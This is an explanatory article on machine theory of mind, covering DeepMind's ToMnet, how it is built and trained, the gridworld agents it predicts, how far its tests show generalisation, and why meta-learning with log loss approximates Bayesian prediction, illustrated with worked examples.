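# Neural Networks That Learn to Predict Other Agents in Gridworlds

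## The prediction task and the ideas behind it

Machine theory of mind is a branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to predict what other agents will do, and sometimes what they want or believe, by watching them act. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or an animal. In most of this work, the agents are small programs that move around a simulated grid. Since 2018, one line of this research has used neural networks that learn to make these predictions from many examples of agents.

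In a typical problem, an agent starts on an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured squares, passes the nearest square and stops on the pink one. The network, known as the observer, receives a record of that walk. It then receives a new maze, with the same agent inside but the walls and coloured squares in other places, and must predict the agent's next step and the square where it will finish. Pink is the natural guess, but a good observer should predict blue if walls shut the agent into a chamber with only the blue square and every further step carries a penalty. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, posed problems of this kind to an observer named the ToMnet.

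### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from psychology. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined it in 1978 for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of mental states, when they were asking whether chimpanzees have this ability (Leslie, 1994). It is called a "theory" because nobody can observe another mind directly, so people infer beliefs and desires from what others do.

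The best-known test of this ability is the Sally-Anne task. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally has the false belief that the marble is still there. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside what they know about where the marble is. According to Leslie, children can do this by about age four, while many three-year-olds still answer with the marble's real location.

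In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave autistic children, children with Down's syndrome and typically developing children a test taken from an earlier puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. According to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, the autistic children systematically failed, while those with Down's syndrome passed.

Psychologists use false beliefs in these tests because when Sally's belief is true, a child can answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. Her belief has to be false for the answer to show whether the child is tracking both what she believes and where the marble really is. Infants and apes can hardly state such an inference, so experimenters measure where they look in anticipation, or whether an agent's behaviour surprises them. Rabinowitz and colleagues borrowed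 this indirect method for their gridworld version of the test, since a network that predicts only actions cannot state a belief either.

### What belongs to the world and what belongs to the agent

A gridworld is a simulated world of squares in which time advances in steps and the agent occupies one square at a time. In the ToMnet experiments, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and the outcome of each action is certain. Some squares hold objects that the agent consumes when it reaches them. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each available action in every situation. *Reward* is the number the agent receives for what happens, such as a large amount for reaching the pink square and a small deduction for every move. An agent that plans or learns tries to collect as much reward as possible.

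*Partial observability* means that the agent cannot see the whole state of its world. For example, it may see only a 5-by-5 window centred on itself and have to remember the rest, guess it or act without it. Such a decision problem is usually called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If the agent can see the whole state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

In the standard definition, the reward and the limits on what the agent can see are part of the problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues made both part of the agent instead. Their world consists only of a set of states S, a set of actions A and a rule T for how each action changes the state. Each agent has its own observation function ω (what it can see), reward function R, discount factor γ (how much it values later reward against immediate reward) and policy π. Two agents in the same maze can therefore head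 for different squares, or one can walk past an object that the other would have noticed. The observer must predict an agent's behavior even if the agent moves at random or has learned a poor strategy.

The observer, by contrast, receives the complete state of the grid and the agent's action at every step. It does not receive any of the agent's parameters, such as its rewards, field of view or policy, or even a label to tell one agent from another. For each prediction, it receives zero or more of the agent's past episodes (an episode is one run through one maze), sometimes the opening moves of the current episode, and then a query state, which is the situation in which it must predict what the agent will do.

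The observer sees the whole grid, which makes its task easier than much of ordinary social life, where people often have to work out what someone else knows that they don't. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave it for later work.

### Two older ways of reading goals from behaviour

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour was an established problem long before 2018. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and the program learns behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, instead tries to extract the reward from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal.

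The central difficulty for Ng and Russell was degeneracy, their term for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The agent that walked to the pink square may value only pink, or it may value blue almost as much but have found it too far away. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every walk equally good. Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which is a natural heuristic but adds an assumption about the agent. If the agent was mistaken about where blue was, a method that assumes optimal behaviour will attribute the resulting behaviour to a preference.

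Bayesian inverse planning asks instead which goals and beliefs would make a planner produce the observed actions, and how probable each of them is. The fullest early account is by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They begin with a forward model. Given a goal and a maze, a planning algorithm computes the cost of reaching the goal by way of each possible move, and the agent chooses cheaper moves with higher probability. A parameter β sets how strictly: with a high β the agent nearly always takes the shortest path, with a low β it wanders. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

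P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The first factor on the right comes from the planner. The second is the prior, the probability of each goal before the agent has moved.

One of their mazes illustrates the rule. A wall with a gap in it blocks the agent's way, and the agent goes round the wall instead of through the gap. The gap would have been a short cut to goal B, so the detour is evidence against B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that goals A and B are equally likely at first, and that an agent would take the detour with probability 0.5 if heading for A and 0.1 if heading for B. After the detour, the probability of A is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 0.83. The model predicts the next move by averaging the predictions for each goal, weighted by the goals' probabilities. If a step north has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, the prediction is 0.83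 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2, or roughly 0.70.

Baker and colleagues tested their model of human judgement against ratings from sixteen participants. The participants watched animations of "aliens" crossing grids 17 squares wide and 9 high, and rated how likely each of three marked goals was when the animation paused. The version of the model that best matched the ratings allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally along the way. The participants, too, gave B a lower probability once the agent had passed up the gap.

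The method needs little data about any particular agent because the principle of rational planning also applies in new mazes. Prediction in unfamiliar mazes was not new in 2018. The model in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) could already predict how an agent would act in new situations or when the constraints around it changed.

This approach requires a person to write the model of the agent. In the 2009 study, the researchers wrote each version by hand. One gave the agent a single fixed goal, another let the goal change along the way, and a third allowed a subgoal before the final one. They fitted only a few numbers to the participants' ratings, such as the probability that the goal changes after a move. The researchers describe these versions as surely much too simple for the full range of goals that people attribute to one another. They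 also assumed that the agent sees the whole maze, so the model cannot represent a false belief like Sally's. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the framework to infer beliefs together with desires, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the agent perceives. Each addition enlarges the set of explanations to search, and the planner has to work out the likely behaviour under each one. This is manageable for three goals in a small maze, but much less so for every combination of a goal, a belief about five objects and a field of view, and the computation starts again for each new agent.

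### The proposal of 2018: every agent is a task

Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed learning the model of the agent instead of writing it by hand. They treated this as *meta-learning*, which means training over many related tasks so that a new one can be learned from little data. Here each agent is a task. During training, the observer network is given a few episodes from each of many agents and predicts each agent's behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights according to the errors. Memorising one agent would not help with the next, which will differ, so the network does better by learning how agents of this kind generally behave and how to tell quickly what sort of agent it is observing.

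"Machine Theory of Mind" uses Bayesian terms to describe the two results of training its network, the ToMnet. The trained weights hold a "general theory of mind", which corresponds to a prior over the behaviour of all agents in the population. From a particular agent's episodes, the network then computes an "agent-specific theory of mind", a summary that corresponds to a posterior. The ToMnet has separate parts for summarising an agent's past, following its current episode and making the predictions.

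The computational gain comes from *amortised inference*, in which a network learns to output the result of an inference directly, so most of the computation happens once, during training. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted this speed because an observer has to keep up with an agent as it acts. They also argue that writing agent models by hand becomes more intractable as the agents become complicated neural networks.

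Baker and colleagues had made the opposite case in 2009, pointing out that methods that estimate behaviour from data need a large set of earlier observations, whereas an abstract principle such as rationality does not. Meta-learning still needs that data, but mostly from a population of agents rather than from each individual. A handful of episodes may be enough to predict a new agent, but only after the network has trained on many others, which somebody has to choose. That choice builds in assumptions that the older models stated in equations, and makes them harder to inspect.

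The set-up resembles *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to do what a demonstrator does. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce recorded actions from the situations in which they were taken. Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish their task from imitation learning in several ways. Their observer need not be able to carry out the behaviour, and it may predict something other than single actions, such as which object the agent will end up consuming. It may also know more than the agent it watches, and must then predict the agent's errors. If the pink square moves while the agent is looking elsewhere, the observer should predict that the agent will go to the old location, even though an imitator trying to collect pink should go to the new one.

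### What the work was for

The reason Rabinowitz and colleagues emphasize most is interpretability, making the behaviour of artificial agents understandable to people. They note that even with a complete list of a network's weights, people can tell little about what patterns it exploits or where it might go wrong. People predict each other using coarse models of what the other person wants and knows, without estimating the activity of anyone's neurons. Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped that an observer could supply similar models of artificial agents, as an intermediary between the machine and the person, without any redesign of the agents.

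The researchers also expected such models to matter for value alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people want) and for flexible cooperation among agents that have to anticipate one another. These were hopes for later systems, since the 2018 observer does not act in the gridworld it watches and all the agents it observes are simulated.

The 2018 experiments also do not compare the model's predictions with human judgements. Some of the designs follow Baker and colleagues, but Rabinowitz and colleagues state that they did not immediately seek to explain human judgements and left alignment with them to future work. The older studies scored a model by its agreement with human observers, whereas the ToMnet is scored against what the simulated agent did. A model could therefore score well without reasoning anything like a person, and also without being useful for predicting people.

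### An unsettled definition

Researchers still disagree about what a machine must do to have a theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, contends that the field had never formally defined its subject and had been "shooting in the dark". His definition has two steps. A learning process maps an agent, or a class of agents, to a model, and the model maps the current environment to a collection of "insights" about that agent, such as its next action, intention or emotional state. The learning process itself keeps changing as new evidence comes in.

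The ToMnet fits the outline well enough, since it summarizes an agent from a few episodes and then, given a maze, makes predictions. It fits the eight principles Cuzzolin attaches to the definition much less well. Among other things, they require an observer to keep learning throughout its life, begin by simulating itself, learn by interacting as well as watching, and seek evidence when it is unsure. The ToMnet does none of these, because it trains once and never acts. Cuzzolin takes the principles largely from research on human cognition and has not yet built a working system from his scheme, so it is an open question whether a machine needs all eight to predict well.

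He also argues that a theory of mind must explain behaviour, and criticises pattern-recognition methods for predicting it without being able to give a reason. Rabinowitz and colleagues had started from nearly the opposite view, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we understand another agent to the extent that our model of it helps with tasks such as prediction and planning.

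## How the ToMnet is built and trained

The ToMnet consists of three neural networks trained together. The *character net* summarises an agent's past episodes, the *mental state net* summarises the episode in progress, and the *prediction net* combines both summaries with the query state to predict what the agent will do. Rabinowitz and colleagues left out the mental state net in their simpler experiments and used all three networks for agents that were themselves neural networks, whose behaviour could depend on earlier events in the episode.

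Each training example for the full ToMnet uses one agent, such as one that prefers pink objects. The ToMnet receives four complete episodes of that agent, each in a different maze, and the beginning of a fifth, which the training procedure cuts at a random step. If the agent walked for 20 steps and the cut falls at step 7, the steps before the cut go to the mental state net and the grid at step 7 becomes the query state. The ToMnet has to predict what the agent did from step 7 onwards. Sometimes the cut falls at the very start, and then the ToMnet has information about the agent's behaviour only from the past episodes.

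### Past episodes become eight numbers

Each step of an episode enters the network as a stack of 11-by-11 grids called feature planes. One plane marks the walls, one marks the agent's position, and each object has its own plane. The number of these planes, K, is 7 in mazes with five objects. The agent takes one of five possible actions, which is recorded as a vector of five numbers. Rabinowitz and colleagues copy that vector onto every square of the grid, which adds five more planes. Each step is therefore a tensor (a block of numbers) of shape 11 × 11 × (K + 5), or 11 × 11 × 12 with five objects.

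The character net processes each of these tensors with a five-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every square, and averages the result over the grid. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order and carries a memory from one step to the next, then runs through the whole episode. A final layer reduces its output to eight numbers. The character net does this for each past episode separately and adds up the results:

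e_char,ij = f_θ(τ_ij)

e_char,i = Σ_j e_char,ij, for j = 1, …, N_past

Here τ_ij is the record of states and actions of agent i in maze j, f_θ is the character net with trained weights θ, and N_past is the number of past episodes. The sum e_char,i is the character embedding.

Because the vectors are added, the order of the episodes makes no difference and the same network can handle any number of them. With no past episodes the embedding is zero, so the ToMnet falls back on what it has learned about the population as a whole. Three episodes that all point to pink give a vector three times as long as one such episode, which the prediction net can treat as stronger evidence. Bayes' rule similarly adds the log-probabilities of independent episodes. Averaging the episode vectors, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) do in their variant of the ToMnet in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic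 Traits Attribution*, removes this information about how much evidence there is.

The sum is probably not essential. For the simplest agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a recurrent network over the sequence of past observations instead of adding them, and they obtained similar results with a wide range of architectures.

The three networks are trained end to end, meaning that errors in the final predictions determine the changes to all the weights, including those of the character net. The training data has no labels for what the character net's eight numbers should represent. A number in this embedding comes to reflect the agent's favourite colour only if that helps predict what the agent does.

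### The episode in progress keeps its map

The mental state net reads the current episode up to the step before the query:

e_mental,i = g_φ(τ_ik from step 0 to step t − 1, e_char,i)

Here k is the current maze, t is the step of the query, and g_φ is the mental state net with weights φ. This net begins like the character net but does not average over the grid. Its LSTM is convolutional, so it keeps a separate memory for every square. The resulting mental state embedding has the shape 11 × 11 × 32, or 3,872 numbers, compared with eight in the character embedding.

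The two summaries differ in size because they serve different purposes. The character embedding has to be useful in a new maze, where the old positions of walls and objects no longer matter. The mental state embedding applies only to the current maze, where it can matter a great deal whether the agent has already walked past the pink square. If the query falls at the start of the episode, the mental state tensor is all zeros because nothing has happened yet.

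The formula includes the character embedding because the same walk can leave two agents with different information. An agent with a wide field of view may have seen an object that a blind agent walked past without noticing. But the appendix of "Machine Theory of Mind" omits this input from its list of the mental state net's layers, so anyone rebuilding the network has to choose between the two descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues feed the character embedding into the corresponding part of their model.

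The name "mental state" describes this tensor's intended role. In the basic version, training does not compare the tensor's contents with what the agent believes or wants, so the tensor could store beliefs or just mark the squares the agent has visited.

### Three predictions and their losses

The prediction net copies the eight character numbers onto every square, as the other networks do with actions, and stacks them with the mental state embedding and the query state. With five objects, this gives 8 + 32 + 7 = 47 planes. A shared five-layer convolutional network processes the stack, and three smaller networks, called heads, each make one prediction from the result. Each head has its own loss, a number that is large when the prediction is poor and which training is meant to reduce.

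The action head gives a probability to each of the five possible actions. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took:

L_action = −log π̂(a_t | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

Here x_t is the query state, a_t is the agent's next action and π̂ is the predicted policy. If the head assigns the correct action a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. A head that assigns all five actions equal probability has a loss of 1.61.

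The consumption head predicts which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode. Each object receives its own probability between 0 and 1, and the loss adds up over the objects:

L_consumption = −Σ_k log p(c_k | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

In this formula, k indexes the objects, and c_k records whether the agent consumed object k. The probabilities need not sum to one, because an agent may consume two objects or run out of time without reaching any. This head makes the ToMnet predict more than the next move, since two agents may both step north while heading for different squares.

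The third head predicts the *successor representation*, an idea that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It is a map of where the agent will spend its time from now on, with later steps counting for less. Rabinowitz and colleagues compute the correct map from the path the agent went on to take:

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_Δt γ^Δt · I(s_{t+Δt} = s), for Δt = 0, …, T − t

The indicator I equals 1 if the agent is on square s at that step and 0 otherwise. The discount γ sets how fast later steps lose weight, T is the end of the episode, and Z scales the map so that its values sum to one.

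Suppose the agent stands on square A at the query, moves to B and then reaches C, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.5, the three squares receive weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their sum Z is 1.75, so A gets 1/1.75 = 0.571, B gets 0.286 and C gets 0.143. Every other square gets zero. The ToMnet predicts one map for each of three discounts, and the same walk gives a different target for each:

| Discount γ | Weights before scaling | Z | A | B | C |
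|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 2.71 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.299 |
| 0.99 | 1, 0.99, 0.98 | 2.97 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 |

If the agent had stayed on A for one step before moving to B, the weights at γ = 0.5 would have been 1 + 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for C, and A's value would have been 1.5/1.875 = 0.8. The three maps differ much more on longer walks. A visit ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.001 at γ = 0.5 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. The γ = 0.5 map therefore shows the agent's immediate surroundings, while the γ = 0.99 map shows nearly its whole route.

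The loss compares the predicted map ŜR with the correct one, square by square:

L_SR = −Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) · log ŜR_γ(s)

This loss does not fall to zero even when the prediction is perfect. For the walk from A to C at γ = 0.5, its minimum is about 0.96. The target comes from a single walk, but an agent that acts partly at random might have gone another way. Over many examples, the ToMnet does best by predicting the average of the maps such an agent would produce.

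Training averages the losses over the agents in a batch and gives the three kinds of prediction equal weight. Some later experiments add a fourth head that predicts the agent's beliefs, or a penalty that limits how much information the embeddings can carry.

### How much training it takes

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained every ToMnet in batches of 16 agents. The ToMnets for the simplest agents trained for 40,000 batches (640,000 agent samples), and all the others trained for 2 million (32 million agent samples). One of the larger experiments had only 120 training agents. If each was sampled equally often, the ToMnet trained on each one about 267,000 times, with different past episodes and queries.

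The ToMnet's weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new agent only by computing new embeddings. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues list more data-efficient training among the needs for future work. They did not systematically tune the architectures or training settings but chose "sensible-looking values", so a more careful search might have given better results.

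How the agents are mixed during training can matter as well as their number. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ToMnet in a different gridworld, where agents look for a key and then a door in their preferred colour. Their 32 agents differed in colour preference, field of view and search strategy. Half searched by walking at random, while the others guessed where an object might be and went there to check. The researchers labelled each agent's current intention (to find an object, go to it or pick it up) and trained the ToMnet to predict it.

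When every batch mixed all kinds of agent, the ToMnet predicted the random searchers' intentions correctly 88 per cent of the time. When it instead trained on one type at a time, for 30,000 batches each, and never saw earlier types again, accuracy fell to 53 per cent with one order of types and 37 per cent with the other. Accuracy on single actions fell much less, from 39 per cent to 38 and 32. The variant that Nguyen and colleagues designed did somewhat better but also lost much of its accuracy on intentions. These figures are averages over six runs in one environment, so the size of the loss may be quite different elsewhere, but they show that a ToMnet can depend on seeing its whole population throughout training. Data from a person who spends one month with one group of people and the next month with another would not meet that condition.

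### The agents in the original experiments

Rabinowitz and colleagues made three broad populations of agents, and trained separate ToMnets on them. They kept the general design of the ToMnet and changed its capacity and some of its parts:

| Observed agents | Past evidence for each agent | Character embedding | Mental state net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 0 to 10 single steps | 2 numbers | No |
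| Planners, full episode | 1 episode | 2 or 8 numbers | No |
| Planners, snapshots | 0 to 10 single steps | 2 numbers | No |
| Planners, some with high move costs | 0 to 5 episodes | 2 or 8 numbers | No |
| Deep reinforcement-learning agents | 4 episodes | 8 numbers | Yes |

The random agents have no goals. Each chooses among the five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever the maze looks like. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how uneven the probabilities are. With α = 0.01, an agent nearly always takes the same action, while with α = 3 it spreads its choices more widely. The paper calls the agents that share a value of α a species. Each training set contained 1,000 agents, and the ToMnet had to predict only an agent's first action in a new maze.

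The planners see the whole maze and choose the best route through it using *value iteration*, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of the best total reward obtainable from each square until the estimates settle. A maze contains four objects and up to four randomly placed walls, and the episode ends when the agent consumes an object or after 31 steps. A planner's rewards for the four objects also come from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so nearly all the reward usually falls on a single object. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the planner's total reward, and bumping into a wall subtracts 0.05. A walk of 30 moves subtracts only 0.30, so a planner will normally cross the whole maze to reach a favourite object with a reward of almost 1.

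In one experiment, a fifth of the planners lost 0.5 reward per move instead. Two extra moves then cancelled out the reward for reaching the favourite object, so these agents generally went to the nearest object. The ToMnet had to distinguish a strong preference for an object from a high penalty for moving.

The third population consists of neural networks trained by trial and error with a version of UNREAL, a deep reinforcement-learning system. Their mazes have up to six walls and a time limit of 51 steps. A fifth object, the subgoal, gives a reward of 1 without ending the episode. Reaching any of the other four objects ends the episode, but only the agent's preferred object gives a reward, also of 1. To collect both rewards, the agent has to visit the subgoal first and avoid the other three objects on the way. Each move carries a penalty of 0.005. The web version of the appendix to Rabinowitz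 and colleagues' paper also specifies a penalty of 1 for finishing without reaching one of the four terminal objects.

In the main experiment these agents belong to three species:

- Blind agents cannot see the maze. They receive only their own last action and reward, but they have an LSTM and can remember a sequence of them.
- Sighted agents without memory see a 5-by-5 window around themselves and react to whatever is in it at that moment.
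- Sighted agents with memory have the same window and an LSTM, so they can return to an object that they saw earlier.

The ToMnet receives no species labels, so when a blind agent and a sighted one start on the same square, it can distinguish them only by their past behaviour.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 networks to produce these agents and those of the later experiments. They combined five fields of view, two architectures (with and without memory) and two network depths to make 20 conditions. In each condition they trained 33 networks from different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the chance events of its training. Of each 33, they kept the 20 networks with the highest average reward and randomly assigned ten to the ToMnet's training set and ten to its test set.

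The last step quadrupled the number of agents without further training. The researchers took a network that had learned to prefer blue and swapped two of the object planes in its input, so that pink objects appeared in the plane that had held blue ones during training. The agent then pursued pink in the maze. Repeating this for each colour turned ten networks into 40 agents. With three species, the main experiment had 120 agents for training and 120 for testing.

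### What "held-out" means in these tests

The ToMnet never trained on the behaviour of the 120 test agents. The researchers split the networks before they permuted the colours, so no test agent is a recoloured copy of a training agent. A ToMnet that had only memorised the training agents would fail on the test agents.

The test agents still closely resemble the training agents. They have the same architectures and learned the same task, with the same rewards and algorithm, in mazes from the same distribution. They prefer the same four colours and passed the same selection for high reward, which removed the weakest networks from both sets. Only their random seeds are new. Networks with different seeds can develop different habits, such as following walls clockwise or anti-clockwise, but a new seed does not give an agent a new mechanism for seeing, remembering or choosing.

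There are also fewer independent test cases than test agents. Each set of four recoloured agents shares one network and therefore its habits, so the 120 test agents come from only 30 trained networks. The 40 held-out agents in the first false-belief tests come from ten networks.

The losses reflect this similarity. For the full ToMnet, the action loss was 0.72 on new episodes from the training agents and 0.73 on the test agents, or a typical probability of about 0.48 for the correct action in both cases. The loss for consumed objects was slightly lower on the test agents (0.14, compared with 0.16), as was the loss for the successor representation (2.04, compared with 2.16). The ToMnet had learned regularities that apply beyond the agents in its training set. But because the test agents were no harder to predict, the test shows little about how far those regularities extend.

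New planners are even less novel. Each is drawn from the same distribution as the training agents, and nearly all its reward usually falls on one of four objects, so the ToMnet has almost certainly trained on planners with the same favourite. The difficult part is identifying that favourite from the evidence and working out the planner's route through an unfamiliar maze.

The ToMnet had trained on all three species of deep reinforcement-learning agent before it was shown the test agents. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) therefore overstates the result when it credits the ToMnet with good generalisation to a "new specie of agents". A test of that claim would train the ToMnet on, for example, blind agents and sighted agents without memory, and then show it agents with memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues report a comparable test only for the random agents, in which a ToMnet trained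 on one value of α predicted agents from that species better than agents from another.

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) similarly criticise the original tests for drawing training and test episodes from the same distribution, which makes it difficult to measure how abstract or flexible the model's performance is. Their benchmark requires a model to combine what it learned in different training scenarios to handle a new one.

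*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) also tests different kinds of novelty separately, using simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. One test set contains new agents, with preferences sampled independently of those in training. Another contains familiar agents with combinations of false beliefs that never occurred in training, and a third combines both changes. After half of a walk, the main model named the correct destination in 36.3 per cent of ordinary test episodes, 36.1 per cent with new agents, 34.4 per cent with new beliefs and 38.0 per cent with both. Random guessing would give about 4 per cent. With 480 episodes in each set, the differences between the four results are too small to rank the kinds of novelty by difficulty. All the pedestrians also follow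 the same procedure, choosing a type of activity, then a place they believe is open, and then a nearly shortest path to it.

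## Inferring an unfamiliar agent's habits and goals from a few episodes

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested how well the ToMnet infers an agent's character from past episodes, first with random agents and then with planners, whose behaviour depends on a goal. The random agents' habits are so simple that Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for the best possible prediction. The training loss pushes the ToMnet towards the same predictions, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

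### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

Consider all the training examples in which the ToMnet has seen an agent take one step, to the left, and must predict its first action in a new maze. Many different agents produced these examples, and the ToMnet has no labels to tell them apart. Suppose that 96 per cent of them go left again. If the ToMnet assigns probability q to "left", its average loss, counting only whether the agent goes left, is

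−0.96 log q − 0.04 log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.28 at q = 0.80, 0.17 at q = 0.96 and 0.19 at q = 0.99. It is lowest when q equals the true share of agents that go left, so a network that keeps reducing its loss will move its prediction towards that share. The same applies to every other piece of evidence.

The general argument is in Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind report that has Rabinowitz among its many authors. Let θ stand for whatever distinguishes one agent from another, P(θ) for how common each kind of agent is in the population, D for the evidence about the current agent and x for the query state. The prediction with the lowest average log loss is

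P(a | x, D) = Σ_θ P(θ | D) · P(a | x, θ)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It is the average of the probabilities that each kind of agent would choose action a, weighted by how probable each kind is given the evidence. Any other prediction has a higher average loss, and the difference equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this distribution and the predicted one.

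Sampling agents during training makes it unnecessary to calculate P(θ | D). Agents that seldom step left are rare among the examples that begin with a step to the left, so those examples already contain each kind of agent in the proportion given by Bayes' rule. The loss depends only on what the agent did, not on θ, so the network has to average over the properties it cannot observe.

In this sense, the trained weights hold both a prior and the method of updating it, while the character embedding carries the evidence. The posterior is a distribution over hidden properties of the agent, not over the network's own weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) makes the same distinction for this kind of result in other networks.

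### How closely real networks approach it

The argument describes the lowest possible loss, which a real network may not reach. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent the optimal predictor, that it trains on many samples and that training finds the minimum. The network's memory must be large enough to hold everything relevant from the past and must start in the same state for every agent. For inputs that never occurred in training, accuracy depends on how the network happens to generalise.

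In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. In three of these tasks, an LSTM predicted which of three outcomes would come next. The outcomes' probabilities were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution and stayed fixed within each sequence, which makes this almost the same problem as predicting a random agent. The networks trained on sequences of 20 observations, and across ten training runs per task, their predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

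The researchers also compared the networks' memories with the statistics that an optimal predictor needs. They could translate a network's memory into those statistics accurately, but the reverse translation was less reliable. They attribute this to the networks keeping unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same prediction about a coin, but they may leave an LSTM in different states.

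All of these tasks were simple enough that the exact answer could be computed. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in harder tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal solution, or training may not converge to it.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how limited capacity affects transformers. In one task, each symbol in a sequence stood for a pair of independent parts, and the hidden code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, an exact Bayesian predictor lost 0.038 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source. By the same measure, two transformers with two layers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs (0.124). Transformers with eight layers and more training lost 0.040. A network can learn to predict reasonably well without finding the structure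 it needs to make full use of its evidence.

The amount of evidence also matters if it differs between training and testing. In *Universal priors* (2026), transformers trained on sets of n observations and were tested on sets of a different size, n_test. Their estimates were very close to those of a Bayesian calculation that gives each observation a weight of n/n_test. By that rule, a network trained on ten observations would give each one half its proper weight if it received twenty. The ToMnet has a different architecture and may not follow the same rule, but for random agents it trained on at most ten past observations, so the theory gives little basis for predicting what it would do with fifty.

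### A worked example with random agents

For the random agents, whose five action probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, the posterior predictive distribution reduces to counting:

P(next action is a) = (α + n_a) / (5α + n)

Here n is the number of past actions the observer has seen, and n_a is how many of them were a. The prediction is calculated as if the observer had already seen each of the five actions α times. With α = 3, these imaginary observations total 15, so one real observation changes the prediction only slightly. With α = 0.01, they total 0.05, so one real observation almost determines the prediction.

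| Evidence | P(left) if α = 0.01 | P(left) if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No past actions | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One "left" | 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Five "left" | 5.01/5.05 = 0.99 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

Before the observer sees any evidence, its predictions for the two species are identical. But it should draw different conclusions from the same action depending on the species, so a prior affects how the observer interprets evidence as well as its default guess.

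The ToMnet was not given this formula. It received pictures of whole mazes and had to learn that only the agents' past actions matter, not the walls or objects. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on each species and plotted its predictions against the exact values after zero, one and five observations of the same action. ToMnets trained on species with a lower α learned to predict more one-sided habits. The researchers described the ToMnet as approximating Bayes-optimal inference but did not quantify the remaining gap. They did not find the agreement with the exact values surprising, given what was already known about meta-learning, and presented it as showing that the first step in reasoning about another agent is an inference problem.

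The embedding also fits the theory. The exact posterior depends on α and the five action counts. Since α is the same for every agent in a species, the network's weights can store it, and the embedding needs to encode only the counts. When the researchers plotted the two-number embeddings, the agents separated along distinct directions according to how often they had taken each action. Two numbers can be enough for a near-deterministic species because each agent repeats one action nearly every time, leaving little to record beyond which action it is.

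### A population with two species

The researchers then trained one ToMnet on a mixture of near-deterministic agents (α = 0.01) and more variable ones (α = 3). An ideal observer would have to infer both an agent's species and its own habits, which statisticians call hierarchical inference.

Suppose both species are equally common. A first "left" is no help in telling them apart, because across each species as a whole "left" has a probability of 0.2. The probability that the agent is near-deterministic stays at 0.5, and the prediction for another "left" is the average of the two species' predictions:

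0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.61

If the agent does go left again, the species become distinguishable, since a repeat is much more likely from a near-deterministic agent:

P(near-deterministic | left, left) = 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.25) = 0.79

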